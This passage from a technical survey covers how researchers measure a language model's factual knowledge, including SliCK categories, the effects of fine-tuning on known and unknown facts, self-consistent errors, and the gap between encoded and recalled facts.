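Exact match also causes some errors. When the researchers read 100 rejected answers, they found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the reference answer, and four were either more specific or less specific than the reference answer. For the Benedict question, exact match would have rejected "Minnesota", the state that contains Hubbard County.

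### What the categories predicted

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata facts. Gekhman and colleagues report that 24 per cent were HighlyKnown, 23 per cent MaybeKnown, 17 per cent WeaklyKnown and 36 per cent Unknown, although their counts for the training questions give 24, 25, 17 and 34 per cent. The shares varied widely between relations. About 71 per cent of questions about the country where something was created were HighlyKnown, compared with 3 per cent of questions about where a person was educated.

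They then fine-tuned each copy of the model on 6,142 questions, either from a single category or from the natural mix of all four, and tested it on other questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent. All columns except the last show results from the point in training when each copy did best on a separate set of questions, which was after five to ten passes through the training data.

| Training questions | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All, after 50 passes |
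|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 41.8 |

Accuracy on Unknown questions never exceeded 3.2 per cent, even after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model really lacked most of these facts. They also report that SliCK predicted such failures better than P(True), which has the model judge whether the reference answer is true. The result shows that the label predicts later failure, but the later test also required the model to produce the answer, so it would miss a fact that the model had stored but couldn't recall.

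Training on MaybeKnown questions gave the best overall result. This surprised the researchers, who thought the HighlyKnown ones might make the best examples. The natural mix did just as well when training stopped early, so including some MaybeKnown questions may be enough.

Long training on Unknown questions did the most damage, reducing accuracy on HighlyKnown questions to 55.8 per cent. The model now gave wrong answers to many questions it had previously answered correctly every time. The damage came late because the model learned Unknown facts more slowly than the others.

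In another experiment, half of the training questions were Unknown, and the researchers replaced the answers to these with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. This means it answered about 36 per cent of all the test questions correctly, compared with 43.0 per cent when it had trained on the real answers, so some of its refusals replaced correct answers.

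All these figures describe one model from 2023. They are useful for understanding the method but say little about current models.

### What 160 failures can rule out

A question that never gets a correct answer may still have a small chance of getting one. If each of n independent answers is correct with probability p, the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the usual upper limit on p after n failures:

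p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 1.9 per cent for 160 failures and about 31 per cent for eight, so a test with only eight answers could miss a fact that the model gives almost one time in three.

SliCK's 160 sampled answers aren't independent, because each prompt is used for 16 of them. If a prompt's solved examples steer the model away from the correct answer, they probably affect all 16. In the extreme case, each prompt would either always or never give the correct answer. The 160 answers would then carry no more information than ten independent ones, and the limit would be 26 per cent. If the correlation between two answers to the same prompt were 0.5, the 160 answers would be equivalent to roughly 160 / (1 + 15 × 0.5), or 19, independent ones, and the limit would be about 15 per cent.

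Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of examples changed the answers. When they used fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model later answered more of the "Unknown" questions correctly, so the smaller tests had evidently missed some knowledge. Someone with a fixed budget would probably learn more from adding prompts than from taking more samples per prompt.

By the same calculation, ten correct greedy answers on a HighlyKnown fact are compatible with a model that would fail on as many as 26 per cent of the possible sets of examples.

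### Guesses that count as knowledge

More sampling reduces the risk of missing a fact the model knows, but it also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. If a model with no information about a person's job guesses it correctly 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 160 independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 99.97 per cent. SliCK would then almost certainly label the fact WeaklyKnown or higher.

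| Independent answers | Upper limit on the success rate after no successes | Chance that a 5% guess succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 26% |
| 8 | 31% | 34% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 160 | 1.9% | 99.97% |

If one correct answer is enough to count a fact as known, no number of sampled answers solves both problems. Requiring a minimum success rate would work better, especially if the rule accounted for how often the same answer appears for other subjects. For example, if the model outputs "journalist" in five of 160 answers about almost anyone, five such answers out of 160 about Scott McGrew are no evidence that it knows his job.

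The low temperature gives some protection, because it makes unlikely guesses rarer. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives "actor" a probability of 50 per cent and ten other jobs, including "journalist", 5 per cent each. At SliCK's temperature of 0.5, "journalist" falls to about 0.9 per cent. It would still appear at least once in 160 independent answers about 77 per cent of the time.

The results after fine-tuning fit with many WeaklyKnown labels coming from lucky guesses. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 6.5 to 17.2 per cent, much closer to accuracy on Unknown questions than on MaybeKnown questions, where it ranged from 36.6 to 69.9 per cent. But facts the model remembers only faintly could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how many labels are due to luck.

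Guessing can also produce MaybeKnown labels, which require at least one correct greedy answer in ten. Of the questions about what type of music someone plays, 45 per cent were MaybeKnown and only 3 per cent HighlyKnown. A model that names a popular genre will often be right. But many musicians play several genres, so a model that knows a musician's work well could also get this label by alternating between true answers when the dataset lists only one.

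### Correct answers and consistent answers

Measuring consistency instead of correctness would give different results. If all ten greedy answers named Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District, they would be consistent, but SliCK would mark all ten wrong. If five answers correctly said "Punta Gorda" and the other five each named a different town, only ten of the 45 possible pairs would agree, but SliCK would still label the fact MaybeKnown.

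A deployed chatbot has no reference answer for a new question, so it can use consistency as a sign of confidence but can't apply SliCK.

Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, sort facts by both the correctness and the consistency of a model's answers. They collect one greedy and six sampled answers, and count a fact as known if any of the seven is correct. They split known facts into three categories much as SliCK does, and unknown facts into three more by how similar the wrong answers are. A model that always names Saturn as the largest planet has a "confident unknown", while one that names Saturn, Mars, Venus and Earth in different answers has an "unconfident unknown". SliCK would put both in the same category. With only seven answers, however, a fact that the model gives one time in three could still be counted as unknown.

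They also combine the categories into a single score, which gives 6 points to a highly known fact, 4 to a weakly known one and 1 to a confident unknown. This treats the categories as equally spaced, which produces odd results. A model that reliably answers half its questions correctly and confidently repeats an error on the rest scores 3.5, which is lower than the 4 scored by a model whose facts are all weakly known, even though that model gets every question wrong under greedy decoding.

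### Movement between categories

SliCK labels describe a model at one point in its training. Researchers can repeat the test later and count how many facts have moved to a higher or lower category, but some facts will move by chance.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured this chance movement by testing an unchanged model twice. They also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small Alibaba model, on its MaybeKnown facts and tested it again. The table gives percentages of each starting category, calculated from the paper's counts.

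| Starting category | Movement | After fine-tuning | Same model tested twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Fell to any lower category | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| HighlyKnown | Fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown | 9.3% | 0% |
| MaybeKnown | Rose to HighlyKnown | 51.7% | 8.5% |
| MaybeKnown | Fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown | 21.5% | 13.6% |
| WeaklyKnown or Unknown | Rose to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown | 10.7% | 5.1% |

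Chance could explain almost half of the falls from HighlyKnown, but the falls past MaybeKnown are probably real losses, because none happened in the repeat test. How often they happen also varies between models. Only 1.1 per cent of HighlyKnown facts fell that far when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA3-8B.

The rise among MaybeKnown facts is expected because the model had trained on them. It had not trained on the WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts, and Li and colleagues suggest that it inferred some of them from related facts. In support, they report that most of the facts that rose from WeaklyKnown to MaybeKnown shared a person, place or thing with the training data. But judging by the repeat test, about half of all the rises in the last row could be noise, so the evidence for this kind of inference is weaker than the total implies.

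In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev et al. (2025) tracked how facts moved between categories, using a three-category version of SliCK. They kept the ten prompts but dropped the sampled answers. This removed the WeaklyKnown category, so any fact that the model never got right with greedy decoding counted as Unknown. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot, had 2,732 HighlyKnown, 3,931 MaybeKnown and 14,373 Unknown facts.

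Unlike the base model that Gekhman and colleagues used, this chatbot sometimes declined to answer, in about 15 per cent of cases. A fact could therefore be classed as Unknown because the chatbot had declined to answer. After training on new facts, it almost stopped declining, and some facts moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown only because it now answered.

Other facts rose because the model overused certain answers. After training on ten new facts, for example, it gave "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times. Overused answers accounted for 27 per cent of the 111 facts that rose from Unknown to HighlyKnown, and for 29 per cent of the 409 that fell from HighlyKnown to Unknown. A model that gives the same answer to many questions will get all ten attempts right whenever that answer happens to be correct, so a HighlyKnown label doesn't rule out a lucky guess.

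### Why new facts displace old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used SliCK labels to study how a model loses facts. They ran 20 prompts per question, each with three solved examples, and kept only four relations with many HighlyKnown facts. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts left out of the training data. Accuracy peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the Unknown facts. It stayed near 96 per cent in a model trained only on known facts, so learning the Unknown facts evidently caused the loss.

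They considered three explanations. Training on unfamiliar facts might teach a model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer, new facts might use up limited storage, or they might interfere with similar facts already stored. To compare these explanations, they taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of real place names, and others had random codes as names.

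With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, while codes never caused a loss of more than 4 points. Under the first two explanations, names and codes should cause similar losses, so the result favours interference. In another test with 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

The researchers reduced the drop in accuracy with self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalised the model during further training if its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

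Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on MaybeKnown facts by about 21 points from its level before training, compared with 13 points for HighlyKnown facts. The same pattern appeared in two larger models. Facts that a model recalls under only some prompts are apparently easier to disrupt, and a simple division into known and unknown would have hidden this difference.

### Cost and cut-offs

Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million runs to label the full dataset, and they give this as one reason for testing only one model. Li and colleagues merged WeaklyKnown and Unknown after fine-tuning partly because separating them takes so much computation.

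The procedure could assign the same labels with far fewer answers. The greedy answers alone are enough to identify HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts, so only the remaining 53 per cent of questions need sampled answers. Sampling only for those questions would reduce the average from 170 answers per question to about 95, and stopping at the first correct sample would reduce it further.

The cut-offs are harder to fix. A fact that the model gets right in one of ten greedy answers falls in the same category as one it gets right in nine. A fact's category also depends on the number of prompts. If a model gets a fact right with 95 per cent of possible prompts, the fact has a 60 per cent chance of being classed as HighlyKnown with ten prompts, but only a 36 per cent chance with the 20 that Kaplan and colleagues used.

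Some later work divides facts by success rate instead. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) sorts them into five groups by the share of sentence templates that a model completes correctly. Using several templates also varies the wording, which SliCK keeps fixed.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated sampling to label individual claims within long answers as known or unknown. A stronger model writes five questions about each claim, and the model under test answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. For Qwen3-4B, 79.4 per cent of the claims that required knowledge counted as known.

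This rule is much harder to pass by guessing. A model that guesses correctly 5 per cent of the time, and contradicts the claim whenever it is wrong, would almost never pass. A model that answers correctly 70 per cent of the time would still fail about half the time, assuming its answers are independent. The rule therefore prevents most false claims of knowledge but also rejects many facts that the model usually gets right.

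Becker and colleagues used the labels to remove unknown claims from training data. When the resulting model wrote biographies, Wikipedia supported 56.2 per cent of its claims, compared with 36.0 per cent after ordinary training on the same data. The model also declined 252 of the 500 requests, up from four, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

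## Wrong answers the model does not doubt

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, repeated sampling reveals the mistake only if the tester has a reference answer. Researchers often call such mistakes unknown unknowns, but people use that term for at least three different things:

- Confident errors are wrong answers to which a model gives a high probability, or which it repeats from sample to sample.
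- Unexamined errors are mistakes that the people testing a system haven't looked for, whatever the system's confidence.
- Unasked questions are ones nobody has thought of, so no test includes them.

Rumsfeld was talking about unasked questions. Machine-learning researchers usually mean confident errors, and they were studying these before large language models existed.

### Paying people to find mistakes

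Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), studied programs that classify web pages, including one that keeps advertisements away from hate speech. They called a low-confidence error a known unknown and a high-confidence error an unknown unknown. In the four-way grid, however, a known unknown is a question the model rightly declines to answer.

Confident errors are hard to find by checking pages at random. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of web pages contain hate speech. If the program misclassifies 5 per cent of both hateful and harmless pages, someone would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page it missed. Checking the pages on which the program is least confident turns up more errors, but misses the confident ones.

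Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people up to 50 cents for each page the program misclassified, with larger payments for more confident errors. The hate-speech program misclassified 27 per cent of the pages people submitted, compared with 9 per cent of a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. In about a quarter of the errors people found, the programs had been 100 per cent confident. The 27 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because people saw the program's classification before submitting a page and could discard pages it had classified correctly.

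Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search for such errors. In their example, a program is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates these pictures, so the program may learn to rely on it and confidently label a white dog as a cat. It would then make the same error on all white dogs. Because errors can cluster in this way, the search groups inputs that have similar features and similar confidence scores. A person checks one input from each group. The search then samples more often from groups where errors have turned up, while still sampling some from groups it has rarely tried. It stops when the budget for human checks runs out.

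### Ten identical answers

Language models can make confident errors too. Suppose three models each answer "What is the capital of Turkey?" ten times. The answers are invented.

| Answers | Pairs that agree | Entropy | Verdict without a reference answer | Verdict with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankara 10 times | 45 of 45 | 0 bits | known | known |
| Istanbul 10 times | 45 of 45 | 0 bits | known | unknown |
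| Ankara 6 times, Istanbul 4 times | 21 of 45 | 0.97 bits | uncertain | partly known |

Without a reference answer, a model that always gives the same wrong answer looks more knowledgeable than one that is right six times in ten, and taking more samples wouldn't reveal the error.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that sampling can't reveal.

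Whether an error counts as "self-consistent" depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent. At 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 94 per cent, and all 15 samples would repeat it about 40 per cent of the time. So for some "self-consistent" errors, the model may still give the right answer fairly often at a temperature of 1.

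Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate errors from correct answers. One was semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two datasets. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
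| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors barely vary in meaning, while some correct answers do vary, so the errors often look more certain. The probe results are more informative because they show that the activations can differ between right and wrong answers even when the samples don't vary. But when the researchers trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its scores on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

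### Ignorance and error

A model might answer "Istanbul" because it lacks the fact, or because something in the prompt leads it away from an answer it can give. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate the two cases as follows:

1. Ask a question in a plain format after three solved examples, and collect one greedy answer and five sampled ones.
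2. If none of the six is correct, label the question HK−, for a hallucination (a false answer) without knowledge.
3. If all six are correct, ask again with a changed prompt.
4. If the new answer is wrong, label it HK+, for a hallucination despite knowledge.

They leave out questions with one to five correct answers, which made up only 3 to 5 per cent of the total.

Some of the changed prompts put pressure on the model, for instance by including wrong answers to other questions. Others only included a request for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but the Arctic fox when the prompt included a request for truthful and accurate responses. Under the changed prompts, models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 24 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly six times, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

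Errors from ignorance were still much more common. On TriviaQA, Llama failed all six attempts on 30.6 per cent of questions. It succeeded on all six for 66.0 per cent, and the instruction to be truthful produced errors on 5.3 per cent of those, or about 3.5 per cent of all questions. Some of the apparent ignorance may be bad luck, however, since a model with a fairly high success rate on a question could still fail six times.

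Simhi and colleagues argue that the two kinds of error need different remedies. Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors made despite knowledge (HK+), but only about 1 to 3 per cent of the others. Part of this difference comes from how they selected the questions. The model answers every HK+ question correctly under at least one prompt, so changing the prompt that caused the error in almost any way gives it a good chance of answering correctly.

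### Certain and wrong despite knowing

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model is certain of its answer when it makes an error despite knowing the correct answer. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next highest, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors still counted as certain.

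Any imperfect threshold lets some errors through, so this result alone could be noise. To test that, the researchers compared two prompts, one written in the voice of a child and the other about two students taking a test. Of the confident errors Llama made on TriviaQA under either prompt, 27 per cent occurred under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4 per cent, so the confident errors recur on particular questions more than chance would predict.

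Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it more confident in its wrong answers. About 20 per cent of errors by the base version of Mistral had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 per cent of errors by the instruction-trained version had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers into a grid by the model's knowledge and certainty.

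| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Cheng and colleagues' rules would count all four kinds as unknown unknowns, because they count every wrong answer as one. Attenberg and colleagues would include only the high-certainty column. Certainty misalignment does not fit well in the ordinary four-way grid, because the model has the fact and is confident, as with a known known, but answers wrongly.

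*HACK* also checks the knowledge labels by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. The researchers added a multiple of the average difference between activations for correct and wrong answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. It corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors made despite knowledge, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of other errors. This supports the labels on average, but steering can't settle individual cases, because it failed on about four-fifths or more of the questions that the models had already answered correctly six times. Its failure on a question is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

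### Agreement in newer models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They sampled 50 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. In 77 per cent of cases, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. By these figures, about 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's errors would pass a filter that required 80 per cent agreement. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and was wrong in 36 per cent of the cases where it did.

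A check on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave a similar result, with 36 per cent of its high-agreement answers wrong, though the check covered only 48 questions with ten samples each. Ding also warns that some answer keys may be mistaken. Some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content for only 56 per cent of questions.

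*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports lower error rates on three medical benchmarks, where eight candidate answers agreed on 55 to 59 per cent of questions and were wrong on 13 to 22 per cent of those. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved documents that argued against the answer changed 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the correct ones.

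That difference is less helpful than it sounds, because correct answers are much more common. If 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, then even at the most favourable of these rates, about 36 wrong answers and 29 correct ones would change, leaving 98 errors unchanged. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes high-confidence errors as persisting despite counter-evidence.

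### Asking a second model

Another way to catch a confident error is to check the answer with a different model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model, which requires no reference answer. Tan and colleagues train a probe on the second model's activations as it processes the answer, after noticing that different models seldom share consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

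Some of the improvement probably comes from using a larger model that knows more. For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model alone scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to at most 0.845, while adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best combination did not use the smaller model's probe.

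A second model can't catch a mistake that it also makes. Ding found 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. The models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, when about five matches would be expected from how often each model picks each letter. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of automatic grading, language models repeated 96 per cent of a specialised model's most confident errors, compared with an expected 50 per cent.

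These figures don't directly contradict the 9.6 per cent, because Ding counted only questions that both models missed, while Tan and colleagues also included those that the second model got right. Multiple-choice questions and grading scales also allow few different wrong answers. In the grading study, human graders had disagreed with each other on most of the disputed cases that had several human grades, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable judgements. Still, agreement between two models is not independent confirmation if both have learned the same misconception.

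### Can a benchmark contain unknown unknowns?

Perhaps no benchmark can contain an unknown unknown, because whoever wrote the question and its reference answer already knows about it. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) uses this idea in its definitions. Its learning program starts aware of only some of the possible situations, and a new situation stops being an unknown unknown once the program reaches it.

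This objection is right about unasked questions, and about unexamined errors once someone has examined them, but not about confident errors. Adding the question about Turkey to a test doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that always answered "Istanbul" will keep doing so unless developers train it further.

Defenders of benchmarks can also reply that benchmarks are meant to estimate how often such errors occur among questions that nobody has checked. Suppose testers draw 1,000 questions at random from those that users ask, and find 60 confident errors. Besides knowing about those 60, they can estimate that the model makes confident errors on about 6 per cent of the remaining questions, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same reasoning on a smaller scale in their search. They remove each input from the pool once someone has checked it, but use the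 result to estimate how many errors remain in the input's group.

An estimate of the error rate depends on how the sample was chosen. The 27 per cent in *Beat the Machine* comes from people looking for the program's mistakes, so it isn't the program's error rate on the web. Random sampling gives a fair estimate but may miss rare errors. Someone who checked 1,000 random pages and found no missed hate speech could conclude only that such misses make up less than about 0.3 per cent of pages, a limit 60 times the rate in the earlier example.

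The rate also depends heavily on the questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, 13 per cent of unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA and 79 per cent on MedXpertQA, a harder set of medical questions. A hospital that relied on the MedQA figure could badly underestimate the model's error rate on its own difficult cases.

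## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues built a test to measure how often a model has stored a fact but can't recall it. One of their examples is the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can't name Oasis might still write "the Boardwalk" if it is given an article about Oasis that stops just before the club's name.

### Encoding and knowing

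In their scheme, a fact connects two things that a passage mentions. The subject comes first and the object comes later. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. The model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1, and a second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or "other", which covers refusals and answers it can't verify. The grade of a question q uses only the correct answers (c) and the incorrect ones (i):

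g(q) = c / (c + i)

A question with three correct answers, one incorrect, two partial and two "other" gets a grade of 0.75. A question passes if its grade is above 0.5. Because the formula ignores refusals, a model that answers correctly once and declines seven times gets a perfect grade. Calderon and colleagues report that partial and "other" answers make up less than 5 per cent of the total.

Two definitions follow, where E is a set of encoding tasks and Q a set of ordinary questions about the same fact:

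- The model encodes the fact if ∃ q in E: g(q) > 0.5.
- The model knows the fact if ∀ q in Q: g(q) > 0.5.

E contains two tasks that imitate the model's training. Both give the model the left context, the whole passage up to the object. In one task, the model continues the text. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence, because a chatbot might continue the text plausibly without mentioning the object. Q contains two direct and two reverse questions. In each pair, one question stays close to the passage's wording and the other is worded as a user might ask it.

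Encoding and knowing correspond to the "some prompt" and "every prompt" conditions of the formal boundaries, applied to different sets of prompts. One success is enough to show encoding, because a model that reproduces a specific fact in any context must have stored it, unless it guessed or worked it out. A model that knows a fact should still answer correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes, so one failure is enough to rule out knowing.

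In the encoding tasks, the model also can't use thinking, the reasoning it writes before its answer, because it could derive a fact it hasn't stored. The test of knowing is run both with and without thinking.

### Five profiles

One of the facts is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The left context describes the band, names the other three musicians and stops at "along with bassist". The direct questions ask for the bassist, and the reverse questions ask which band he formed with the other three. The table shows invented examples of how five models might respond.

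| Profile | With the left context | Four questions, no thinking | Four questions, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names Paterson | Passes all four | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Names Paterson | Names the guitarist as the bassist | Lists the band's members, then passes all four |
| Recall failure | Names Paterson | Names the guitarist | Still names the guitarist |
| Encoding failure | Names someone else | Names the guitarist | Still names the guitarist |
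| Inference without encoding | Names someone else | Names the guitarist | Works out the answer from other facts and passes all four |

Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger model or more training data for encoding failures, and later training that helps the model use what it has encoded for recall failures. They consider inference without encoding the least reliable way to answer correctly, though some facts that seem to be inferred may be stored in a form that the two encoding tasks missed. They leave out facts that a model knows without thinking but doesn't encode, which are very rare and probably result from noise.

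### From Wikipedia pages to 2,150 facts

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, comes from the opening summaries of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the work:

1. It picked up to three names, dates or other items per page that could serve as objects, which gave 33,709 candidates.
2. It rejected those whose left context allowed several answers or made the answer easy to guess. This left 12,031, from which the researchers drew 5,000 with a balance of topics and types of answer.
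3. It wrote the questions and checked them using Google Search. If any question about a fact failed, it dropped the fact.
4. The researchers read the 237 facts for which several leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them.

Each of the final 2,150 facts has ten questions: two to test encoding, four to test knowing, and four multiple-choice versions to test recognition. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered them with and without thinking, producing about 4.5 million answers.

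A faulty question would look like a recall failure, so the researchers also checked 50 facts that three out of four models had got wrong. They found only three errors, which suggests that faulty questions probably explain few of the recall failures.

### What the models had stored

The table gives the profiles of six of the models as percentages of facts. It omits inference without encoding, which accounts for 1 per cent or less of the facts for each model.

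| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly, and fail to recall 11 to 12 per cent even with thinking. These ranges are for Gemini 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5.2, a later release, encodes only 92.1 per cent and fails to recall 17.6 per cent even with thinking, but its recall failures still outnumber its encoding failures by more than two to one.

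They also conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving its recall. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13.0 per cent of facts at 1 billion parameters to 31.6 per cent at 27 billion. However, a model can only have a recall failure on a fact it has encoded, and the larger model encoded over five times as many. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall improved from about 6 to 47 per cent.

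Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones, so most of its errors on rare facts were failures of recall. The gap between popular and rare facts was 5 points for encoding and 21 points for recall, but this doesn't show that popularity affects recall more than storage, because encoding rates near 100 per cent leave little room for a gap. In relative terms, rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to fail the encoding test but, once encoded, only 2.4 times as likely to fail direct recall.

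### What thinking adds

Thinking narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's gap in recall between more and less popular facts to 12.5 points. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 lack this training and reasoned only because they were prompted to. Based on the figures in the table, reasoning recovered about 34 per cent of such facts for GPT-4.1 and 21 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

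Thinking may make answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by chance. This would explain why the Gemma models became less consistent, but not why the models trained to think also became more likely to get most or all of their eight answers right.

The model may instead work out the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider recall more likely, partly because thinking recovered less than 20 per cent of the facts that a model hadn't encoded. This is some evidence for recall, but a model that hasn't encoded a fact probably also has fewer related facts to reason from, as they partly acknowledge.

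In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, sampling up to 100 answers per question from each. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer, in some cases nearly doubling it. The gains were no larger for questions that required several steps than for simple ones, so reasoning probably didn't help mainly by breaking questions into parts.

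They proposed two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, called a computational buffer, every extra token gives the model another round of calculation before it answers, whatever the token means. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 on a set of SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 on EntityQuestions. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler reduced performance on the SimpleQA questions.

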